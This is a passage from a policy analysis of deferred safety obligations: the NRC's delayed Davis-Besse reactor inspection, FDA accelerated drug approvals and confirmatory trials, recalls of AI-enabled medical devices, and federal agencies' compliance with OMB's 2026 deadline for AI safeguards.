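The interim measures were also weaker than they looked. One NRC official described them to GAO as "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature would do little to slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff thought the assigned operator would reduce the risk significantly, but the NRC learned after accepting the offer that FirstEnergy had meant somebody who would also have other duties. Replying for the five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) said that the agency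 resolved the misunderstanding quickly and that it had not affected the risk assessment. The NRC did not write down its reasons for accepting the offer until a year later.

### What the risk estimate left out

The NRC estimated the risk of waiting using much the same arithmetic as for a completion time. It put the chance of a nozzle breaking at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that a break would then damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives an added rate of core damage of about 5.4 in 100,000 per year. The agency estimated the added risk from the seven extra weeks of operation at about 5 in a million, though its own figures give closer to 7 in a million.

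Even the lower figure was ten times the limit of 5 in 10 million for missing equipment. At the estimated rate, that limit would have allowed FirstEnergy a little over three days. In its reply to the auditors, the NRC objected that the limit applies only to equipment outages (NRC, 2004). It instead compared the risk with a guideline for changes to a plant's licence, which allowed an average increase of 5 in a million over a year. The NRC is right that running a risk for seven weeks adds less than running it for a year. But an annual average does not show how high the risk was during those weeks, and the equipment limit was designed to prevent short periods of high risk.

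More seriously, the estimate covered only broken nozzles. FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February and found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it had not gone through the wall, so the staff had been right that no nozzle was about to break off. But during repairs in early March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid from leaking nozzles had eaten through the thick carbon steel and left only about a third of an inch of stainless steel lining. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

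If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its backup systems to prevent a meltdown. GAO cites a preliminary NRC analysis, with large uncertainties, which found that the head could have lasted another two to 13 months from mid-February. FirstEnergy's original date, at the end of March, was about two weeks before the low end of that range. According to the same analysis, a breach was close to certain within about a year of further operation. The risk estimate had put the chance of a broken nozzle at 1 in 50.

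### Why the existing hard gate did not stop the plant

Davis-Besse's technical specifications already prohibited any leak through the vessel and required a shutdown within 36 hours if the operator found one. The rule did not help because nobody had identified the leak. Operators monitored the total coolant loss they could not account for, which was limited to one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one fortieth of that limit.

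Other warning signs included boric acid on the building's air coolers, which workers had to clean off 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. GAO reports that FirstEnergy came to treat this as routine maintenance. Rust also appeared in air filters and on the vessel head. FirstEnergy's records showed that workers had cleaned the head during the 2000 refuelling, but they had not finished the job. The company had also put off a modification that would have made the nozzles easier to inspect for more than a decade, mainly because of cost. A closeout check in 2000 by somebody who looked at the head might have found the corrosion nearly two years earlier.

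By late 2001 the NRC believed Davis-Besse was probably leaking, but thought it needed proof before it could enforce the 36-hour rule. GAO calls this a "Catch-22", because the NRC could get the proof only by shutting the plant down. The inspector general made a similar criticism. Meserve denies that the agency required absolute proof, and points out that the draft order relied on a possible hazard rather than an established leak. If so, the NRC could have ordered the shutdown without proof, and its decision to wait was a matter of judgment.

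In 28 years the NRC had used this power on only one operating plant, Peach Bottom, which it ordered to shut down in 1987 after discovering control room staff asleep on duty. Yet the NRC says plants have shut down many times under their technical specifications. When a completion time runs out, the operator already knows what it has to do. At Davis-Besse, a senior official would have had to sign a shutdown order over the company's objections, with incomplete evidence and about a month to go before the deadline.

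### How cost weighed in the decision

The inspector general concluded that the desire to reduce FirstEnergy's losses drove the delay "in large part". The company had told the NRC that shutting down twice within a few months would be expensive. It also said that it could not get replacement fuel before mid-February, that specialised inspection equipment was scarce, and that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation. One of the NRC's performance goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators. The director of the reactor office said that staff should consider costs as long as a decision maintained safety.

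Meserve rejects the finding. According to the commissioners, the staff first agreed that there was no significant safety concern and only then considered the burden on the company. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute either version, because nobody had documented the key meetings. Cost probably influenced at least the choice of date, since there was no safety reason to prefer 16 February to an earlier one. Without notes, it is impossible to tell whether cost also made the staff more willing to call the risk acceptable.

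The original deadline had been a compromise too. NRC staff told the inspector general that they chose 31 December because it gave operators five months to arrange an inspection, and that the date had no scientific basis. This weakened their position in November, when advisers to the commissioners asked why a plant that was safe to run on 31 December would be unsafe a few days later, and the staff had no good answer. A completion time based on added risk is easier to defend because each extra day adds risk that counts toward a stated limit.

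### The NRC's defence

The commissioners argued that their staff had followed the August request, which allowed an operator to justify a later inspection. The staff had also predicted the cracks correctly. Nobody at the agency knew about the corrosion, and Meserve called judging the decision by what the inspection later found "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The NRC added that FirstEnergy was legally responsible for giving the agency complete and accurate information, and that an inspection on 31 December would have found the same corrosion.

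Much of this is fair. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, so the seven-week delay did not cause most of the damage or most of the roughly $640 million cost of the two-year shutdown. GAO did "not necessarily question" the decision, given what the NRC knew, but criticized how the NRC had reached it.

But the last part of the defence also supports an earlier inspection. If the same hole was there on 31 December, FirstEnergy ran the reactor for seven more weeks with a thin lining holding back the coolant, and nobody could take precautions against a danger they didn't know about. The accurate prediction about cracks is only partly reassuring, because an inspection can also reveal problems that nobody has predicted. Congress's auditors recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the NRC said in 2004 that it did not need it. The NRC has since adopted a written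 procedure for risk decisions about newly discovered problems, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020).

### Deferring a repair and deferring an inspection

An operator that defers a repair knows what is missing, so it can estimate the added risk, check that the backup works and set a deadline that falls before the risk becomes too high. If it defers an inspection instead, it does not know whether it has a gap or how large the gap might be. For example, FirstEnergy's interim measures, a lower temperature and an assigned operator, were meant for a cracked nozzle, and neither would have stopped acid from eating through the head.

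Operators already follow a stricter rule for routine tests. One plant's NRC specifications let the operator extend the interval between tests by up to 25% to fit its schedule. If the operator then discovers that a test is overdue, it has at most 24 hours before it must declare the equipment out of service, which starts the usual completion time. Untested equipment is therefore treated as broken, even if it works. This rule did not cover FirstEnergy's nozzle inspection, because the NRC had requested it in a bulletin rather than making it a condition of the licence.

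The rule can be too strict. Equipment usually passes an overdue test, and shutting down a reactor for a missed one costs money and carries some risk. *Missed Surveillance Requirements* (Davis, 2000) put forward an industry proposal to change the standard 24-hour limit, but stressed that operators should not use the change to miss tests on purpose. More time seems reasonable for a routine test of equipment with a good record. At Davis-Besse, though, the NRC had asked for the inspection because similar reactors had cracked nozzles, and NRC staff expected to find cracks there too, so FirstEnergy had a much weaker case for waiting.

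## Drug approval: evidence promised after the product is on sale

Under a route called accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness before anyone has shown that patients who take it live longer or feel better. The company must then run a study, called a confirmatory trial, to find out, but the drug can be on sale for years before the trial is finished.

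### Approval on an indirect measure

For regular approval, a company usually has to show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, or that it improves a measure known to predict such a result, as cholesterol predicts heart disease. Accelerated approval accepts weaker evidence, an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs, this endpoint is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, which doctors can measure long before they know whether those patients are living longer.

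A drug can improve a surrogate measure without helping the patient. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes large trials of eight antibodies for Alzheimer's disease. The drugs were good at clearing a protein called amyloid from patients' brains, but only two showed any sign of slowing mental decline. A drug can also act on its target as intended but do enough harm elsewhere to cancel the benefit. The early trials tend to be small or short, so they are less likely to reveal rare or delayed side effects.

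The FDA created the route in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when people were dying while they waited for trials to finish. It applies to serious diseases, generally ones with few other treatments. A patient with a fatal disease may not live to see the result of a five-year trial, which is a much stronger reason for deferral than software customers wanting a product sooner.

Some patients gained a great deal. The early HIV drugs came through this route, as did imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated the gain for patients in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2012 and 2020. For each use, they estimated how many patients received the drug before its status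 was settled, then applied the survival results from clinical trials. They estimated that about 179,000 patients gained some 76,000 years of life in total, or five months each on average.

Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the estimated gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. The estimate comes from a model, and ordinary Medicare patients may have done worse than the people in the trials. Still, it suggests that requiring the evidence before sale would have led to many deaths, mainly by delaying a few excellent drugs, and that the value of deferral depends on how quickly drugs that don't help are identified.

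### How companies kept the promise

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed all 278 accelerated approvals granted by the FDA's main drug centre since 1992 and found that 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of these, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four approvals had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. Over four years, the public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

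The inspector general's figure of 35 out of 278, or about one in eight, counts only trials that were overdue in May 2022. It leaves out, for example, a trial that a company finished in 2015, three years late, so the share that ever missed a date was probably higher.

A finished trial may also settle less than it was meant to. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. According to the summary in Maestro Database (2024), 19 had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials and seven had no results yet, which leaves 20 that had improved at least one of the two.

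AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% of the 46 approvals had been withdrawn and 15% still had trials running, which implies that about 29 had been converted to regular approval. At least nine of those were converted without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Across a slightly larger group in the same study, 60% of the conversions relied on surrogate measures. The FDA had let these companies defer the proof of benefit, and it then often accepted another indirect measure when it converted the approvals.

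Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked further back, at 102 uses of cancer drugs that gained early approval between 1992 and 2022 and later received full approval. A third of the confirmatory trials showed longer survival. Only 35 trials reported quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. These figures may understate the benefit, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which narrows the difference in survival.

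Tibau and colleagues also found that uses with a survival benefit converted faster, in a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the rest. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning at approval took longer to convert. One likely reason is that a company with an excellent drug wants the result as soon as possible, while a company with a doubtful one keeps earning money from it until the trial is finished. A late trial is therefore a reason to worry about the drug itself.

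### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a small study that suggested it worked, and required another trial to confirm the benefit. According to The Hospitalist, that trial showed no benefit, and in 2020 the FDA proposed to withdraw the drug.

The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal and 12 years after the drug went on sale. Makena's possible side effects included blood clots and depression. Fortune (2023) reports that FDA staff had already concluded that keeping it available had no benefit.

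The decision was still hard to announce. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) quotes the commissioner, Robert Califf, calling it "tragic" that researchers had found no effective treatment for the condition. When patients and doctors have nothing else to try, a drug that might work can seem better than none, even after it has failed a trial.

Fortune describes Makena as the first drug with this kind of early approval that the FDA formally forced off the market. In earlier cases, the manufacturers complied once the agency made its intention clear. Genentech had fought the FDA over Avastin, but only over its use for breast cancer, and the drug stayed on sale for other cancers.

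About nine of Makena's 12 years on the market passed before the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval, and the withdrawal process took up the rest. Shortening both periods would have required a deadline for the trial as well as a faster hearing.

### The 2022 reform

Congress dealt with both delays in December 2022. The FDA may now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and it can set enrolment targets and milestones. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. Congress also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval, which it can use if a company fails to pursue its trial diligently.

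"Under way" could mean very little, so the FDA proposed a definition in draft guidance, FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). A trial would generally have to meet three conditions:

- a completion date that fits diligent and timely work
- enough progress, and good enough plans, to expect the company to meet that date
- enrolment of patients in the part of the trial that will test the benefit

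The last condition stops a company from counting a preliminary dosing study as a start. To judge progress, the FDA looks at how fast patients are joining and how many hospitals are taking part. If it expects recruitment to fall sharply once the drug is on sale, it may require the company to finish enrolling patients before approval.

Enrolment can collapse once a drug is on sale, which is the main reason to check that the confirmatory trial is under way before approval. A patient who can get a drug from a doctor has little reason to join a trial that might assign them to something else. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors began to use it as part of standard care, enrolment became harder, and the drug changed owners. The current trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval. Tibau and colleagues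 found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already running at approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Companies with better drugs may start their trials earlier, so an early start probably does not account for the whole difference.

The draft allows exceptions for trials that can only be run during an outbreak and for diseases so rare that trials are very hard to organise. The FDA made such an exception in September 2025 for Forzinity, a treatment for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 Americans. It approved the drug and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval. Without the exception, it would have had to start the trial before it had the money.

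### The record up to 2026

Companies seem to have adjusted quickly. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that of 11 new drugs with accelerated approval in 2023, ten had a confirmatory trial under way or completed at approval. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. The change is smaller than it looks, since 79% of the converted cancer uses that Tibau and colleagues studied already had a trial running at approval, before the FDA could require one.

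The refusals are better evidence that the gate works. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*, Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's cancer chief, says nobody should be surprised that the agency has begun turning down drugs whose confirmatory trials are not far enough along. Premier Research, a company that runs clinical trials, describes a 2024 case in which the trial was still comparing doses and had enrolled nobody in its confirmatory part. Other early-approved drugs for the same disease were already available, so patients probably lost less by waiting than Barth syndrome patients would have.

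Withdrawals have also become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The increase began before the reform, and most companies gave up their approvals voluntarily at the FDA's request. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports a recent example. In September, the agency withdrew approval for one of the lung cancer drug's two uses after a trial failed to show longer survival.

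Only one company has contested a withdrawal under the new procedure. The FDA removed its drug, Pepaxto, seven months after proposing to do so. Under the old procedure, this took 30 months for Makena but only 11 for Avastin's breast cancer use. Three cases are too few to show how much the new procedure helps.

The FDA can still choose not to act on a bad result. In 2024 it refused full approval to Ocaliva, a liver drug, after the confirmatory trials failed to show that it reduced deaths or transplants. The agency left the drug on sale while it considered more data, although some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. In 2025, after identifying further safety problems, the agency asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug.

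The FDA went further with Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in boys. It granted full approval for patients who could still walk, although the confirmatory trial had missed its main goal. Treated patients had improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 for placebo. Parents argued that gains on some secondary measures, such as the time a boy takes to stand up, mattered to them. They may be right, but the trial was not designed to test those gains. Several patients later died of acute liver failure.

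It is too early to say whether the trials that started before approval will finish on time. Cancer drugs typically take about three years to convert to full approval, and the first drugs approved under the reform are only now reaching the three-year mark.

### Promises outside the reform

The gate applies only to drugs that go through accelerated approval, and many cancer drugs with similar evidence do not. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a study of 385 cancer approvals over 20 years. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogate measures were regular ones, which do not require a confirmatory trial. This is much like reclassification, because the evidence is still indirect but the requirement to follow it up is gone. Some of those surrogates may be well established for the cancer being treated, but the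 study also found a shift from progression-free survival, the time before the cancer worsens, to tumour response, which predicts survival less well.

The reform also leaves out many safety studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts objected in 2021 that the manufacturer had supplied limited safety data. The agency approved the drug anyway and required a study of about 300 patients, partly to look for liver damage. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. The company had deferred the study meant to detect this harm, as FirstEnergy had deferred its inspection, and patients were exposed to the harm while the study fell behind.

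### Making the start of the work a gate

The reform's approach can be used in other fields. An organisation may deliver a result later, but it must start the work before it gets permission to proceed. For example, an AI developer could be required to begin a long evaluation before releasing a model and finish it afterwards.

Requiring the trial to be under way before approval removes some of the guesswork from a remediation plan. A regulator can check whether 200 patients have joined instead of guessing whether the company will recruit them next year. The company also has to find the staff and money while its approval still depends on doing so. By the time sales begin, it has paid part of the trial's cost, so finishing costs less than starting from nothing.

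Requiring work to start before approval suits work that takes a long time and can begin before the activity it concerns. It would have done little at Davis-Besse, because starting the inspection required the shutdown that FirstEnergy wanted to avoid. It also does nothing to protect people in the meantime, such as a cancer patient who takes an ineffective drug in the first year while the trial is still running.

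Drug regulators can accept waiting for evidence until after a drug is on sale partly because the person who takes the risk is also the person who may benefit, and often has few alternatives. This justification is weaker in practice. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that doctors often do not know a drug's approval status, or do not tell patients that its benefit is still unconfirmed.

### AI-enabled medical devices

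The FDA also regulates medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for disease in scans. Nearly all of them reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require the manufacturer to test the device on patients before selling it. If the manufacturer does no clinical testing and is not required to do any later, the arrangement is closer to a waiver than a deferral.

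*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. The study sorted the devices by the clinical validation described in FDA summaries: none, a test on existing patient data, or a trial that followed new patients.

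Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled, some more than once, in a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices. Still, nearly 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. If four in 100 devices with reported validation were recalled, about ten in 100 devices without it would be. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren and Caiani (2026) found a similar association among 903 devices. Both studies used FDA-authorised devices, so their samples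 probably overlap a good deal.

Neither result shows that missing validation caused the recalls. A company that skips clinical testing may also write worse software or check it less carefully, and a validation study would not fix that. Some manufacturers may have tested their devices without the results appearing in the public summary. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, since somebody has to notice a fault and report it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies' devices may instead have more users to find the faults.

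The study also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, and it could follow devices cleared after 2022 for only a short time. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the figures, but the spokesperson did not identify an error in them.

Lee and colleagues propose either testing devices on new patients before clearance or issuing clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. Their figures give only limited support for requiring new patients. Recalled devices tested on new patients averaged 2.0 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 3.4 for those with no reported validation. If clearances lapsed, a device company with no data by the deadline would lose its clearance automatically. The FDA would be spared having to make the case for taking the product off the market, which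 it had to do at the hearing on the drug Makena.

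## US government use of AI: comply within a year or switch the system off

US government agencies use AI to help read medical scans, match faces against databases and screen job applicants. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, gave them 365 days to apply a set of safeguards to their riskiest uses. Agencies had to switch off any system that missed the deadline.

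The rule comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), in which OMB's director mainly urges agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the safeguards.

### Which uses count as high-impact

The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Software that scores benefit claims would probably qualify, unlike software that sorts an office's email.

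Vought lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing visa applicants, deciding who gets benefits, and hiring federal staff. An agency can find that a system used for one of these purposes does not meet the definition of high-impact.

The wording "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one, so an AI recommendation could count even if an official also reads the file. The memorandum confirms that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote allows for AI that plays some part in a decision without being a principal basis for it. Many government systems fall between these cases because they advise an official who makes the final choice, and most of the later disputes concern such systems.

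### Seven practices and one deadline

An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system against expected real-world results and plan how to reduce its risks | Before deployment |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, have an uninvolved colleague review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk | Before deployment, with later updates |
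| Monitoring | Look for harm to performance, security, privacy or civil rights | During use |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output, and repeat the training | During use |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable for the system and, where practicable, add a fail-safe | During use |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, when appropriate | During use |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | From design onwards |

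An agency has to finish only the testing and the impact assessment before deployment. The other practices continue for as long as the system runs, but the agency still has to prepare most of them in advance. For example, an appeals process that opens six months after launch is of little use to someone who lost a benefit in the first month.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all seven, and had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. For systems already in operation, this deferred the requirements by a year. The memorandum required no interim measures during that year and has no provision for extensions. Under the previous rules, OMB had approved five short extensions for the Department of Homeland Security alone, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology.

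The memorandum is less clear about systems that an agency first deployed during the year. The impact assessment had to come before deployment, but the deadline for documenting the practices was still months away. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a tool that scored job applicants' résumés in January 2026, while its "pre-deployment" testing was still in progress. ICE agents had also used a face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, since May 2025, but by January ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment, monitoring plan, fail-safe or appeals process.

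Agencies had known about most of these requirements for two years. The Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, contained similar ones, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives their deadline as 1 December 2024. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that all 24 of the largest agencies had published compliance plans by autumn 2024.

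### How to keep a system running without the safeguards

An agency can avoid some or all of the practices by calling the use a pilot, granting a waiver, or finding that the use is not high-impact.

A pilot is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- The program is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks that certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, when possible.
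- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes that this exemption was new in 2025. The exemption makes sense for a real trial, because an agency may need to try a system on a few people to learn what it should test. But the memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot could last for years.

The chief AI officer may also waive one or more practices for a particular system if following them would increase risks to safety or rights overall. For example, requiring a person to approve an emergency shutdown might delay one that needs to happen instantly. The officer can instead waive a practice because it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which is a much broader ground. The officer must make the decision personally, explain it in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days,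 publish a summary and renew the waiver every year.

A finding that a use is not high-impact takes less work than a waiver and exempts the use from all seven practices, whereas a waiver may cover only one. Any appropriate official can write such a finding for a use on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, provided that the official notifies the chief AI officer. The agency should publish a summary, but nobody has to renew the finding each year.

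FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found that most agencies had set up a waiver process by the autumn before the deadline, but none reported approving a waiver. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed were high-impact but later determined were not.

OMB's reporting form makes both the pilot route and reclassification harder to check. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency to answer the questions about safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. If the agency changes a system's risk label or moves it back to "pilot", it can leave those answers out of the public yearly inventory of its AI uses.

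### What agencies did by 3 April 2026

The inventories that agencies began posting in January suggested that many still had a lot to do. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted about 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies had labelled high-impact. The entries for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. A blank field does not prove that the safeguard was missing, but some agencies admitted to gaps. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI, which had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, had not completed the required impact assessments.

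In April FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and reported their answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the most encouraging answer. It had filled in every safeguard field for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed its non-compliant uses.

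These are the agencies' own accounts. They show that the deadline led agencies to stop some systems, but not how well the safeguards work on the 90 that continued. Much of OMB's form is multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system without giving the result. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more detail about its precautions a year earlier.

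Other agencies kept systems running despite gaps in compliance. NASA's inventory listed the monitoring plan for its one remaining high-impact use as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot but gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. Under the memorandum, each agency should have switched off any deployed use that still did not meet every requirement.

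Some agencies instead reclassified AI systems as not high-impact. The EPA did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot products at its Oak Ridge laboratory. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, from the independent review requirement for a document search tool at Los Alamos. The department had labelled that tool not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver.

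Five departments neither replied nor posted an updated inventory: Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which probably slowed the paperwork. But the shutdown does not explain why the department left the work so late, and the memorandum makes no exception for shutdowns. A department without enough staff to document a system's safeguards may also have too few to monitor the system.

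### Homeland Security's inventory in July

Homeland Security published its AI inventory update more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its more than 50 high-impact uses. The department had also retired several systems, including ICE's résumé-scoring tool and its "Hurricane Score", which had been used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending.

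The deadline may not have caused either retirement. The department gave no reasons, and ICE was already facing scrutiny over its hiring. Stopping a system can also be less safe than keeping it running. The Coast Guard retired a tool for spotting people in distress in the water, and if the tool worked, people could die without it.

The entry for ICE's licence-plate tool is harder to defend. ICE had listed the tool as operational since September 2025, with every safeguard marked "in progress". In July the agency moved it back to pilot status without explanation and deleted the safeguard fields. The tool may still be small enough to count as a pilot after most of a year in operation, but ICE published nothing to show that it is.

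Customs and Border Protection also downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers from high-impact to not high-impact, without giving a reason. It erased safeguard information it had already published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the agency had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it".

Some changes went in the opposite direction. The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool's risk label to high-impact and described its safeguards, although it said an appeals process was not applicable. ICE disclosed that agents had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, though its January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

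### Telling correct relabelling from evasion

Some of the new labels were probably right. Copilot is mostly an office assistant, and OMB's reporting guidance treats drafting documents and summarising reports as routine uses that agencies can report collectively. If Oak Ridge staff use it that way, the original high-impact label was a mistake, and months of appeals would have helped nobody. An agency that labels everything high-impact also has less time for the systems that could wrongly deny somebody care or lead to an arrest.

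The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, makes a broader version of this case. In August 2026 it advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact, even though hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review itself justifies the decision. OPM thought agencies had been "overly cautious", which might be making federal hiring slower and worse.

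Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, replied that an AI summary or recommendation can have a large effect on who gets the job. OPM's argument works only if the official actually reviews the AI's output, which depends on how much time the official has. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an Agriculture Department IT official's view that staff cuts have made human review of AI unsustainable. This is one official at one department, but if the same is true elsewhere, many findings of "not high-impact" depend on reviews that nobody has time to do.

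The government-wide figures are consistent with either explanation. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had earlier flagged as risky, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label. Agencies that wanted to avoid the safeguards wholesale would probably have removed far more than 32 labels. The 2024 inventories also covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is a wider test than being a principal basis for it, so some uses may have lost the label only because the wording changed.

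FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that the Department of Health and Human Services had labelled only two of nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department flagged an AI tool for reports about the safety of children released from its care. That year's inventory described the tool as also recommending which reports to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 describes only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department labelled this use not high-impact. The new label may well be correct if the department removed the ranking function, but if it only rewrote the description, a mistake by the tool could still delay help for a child in danger.

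Records of how staff use a system would settle many of these cases. An agency could log how often officials depart from the AI's recommendation and how long they spend on each file. Better still, it could hide the recommendation in a random sample of files. Suppose officials reject 30% of applicants whom the AI recommends rejecting, but only 10% of similar applicants when they cannot see the recommendation. The recommendation is then a principal basis for many of the rejections, even if an official signed every one.

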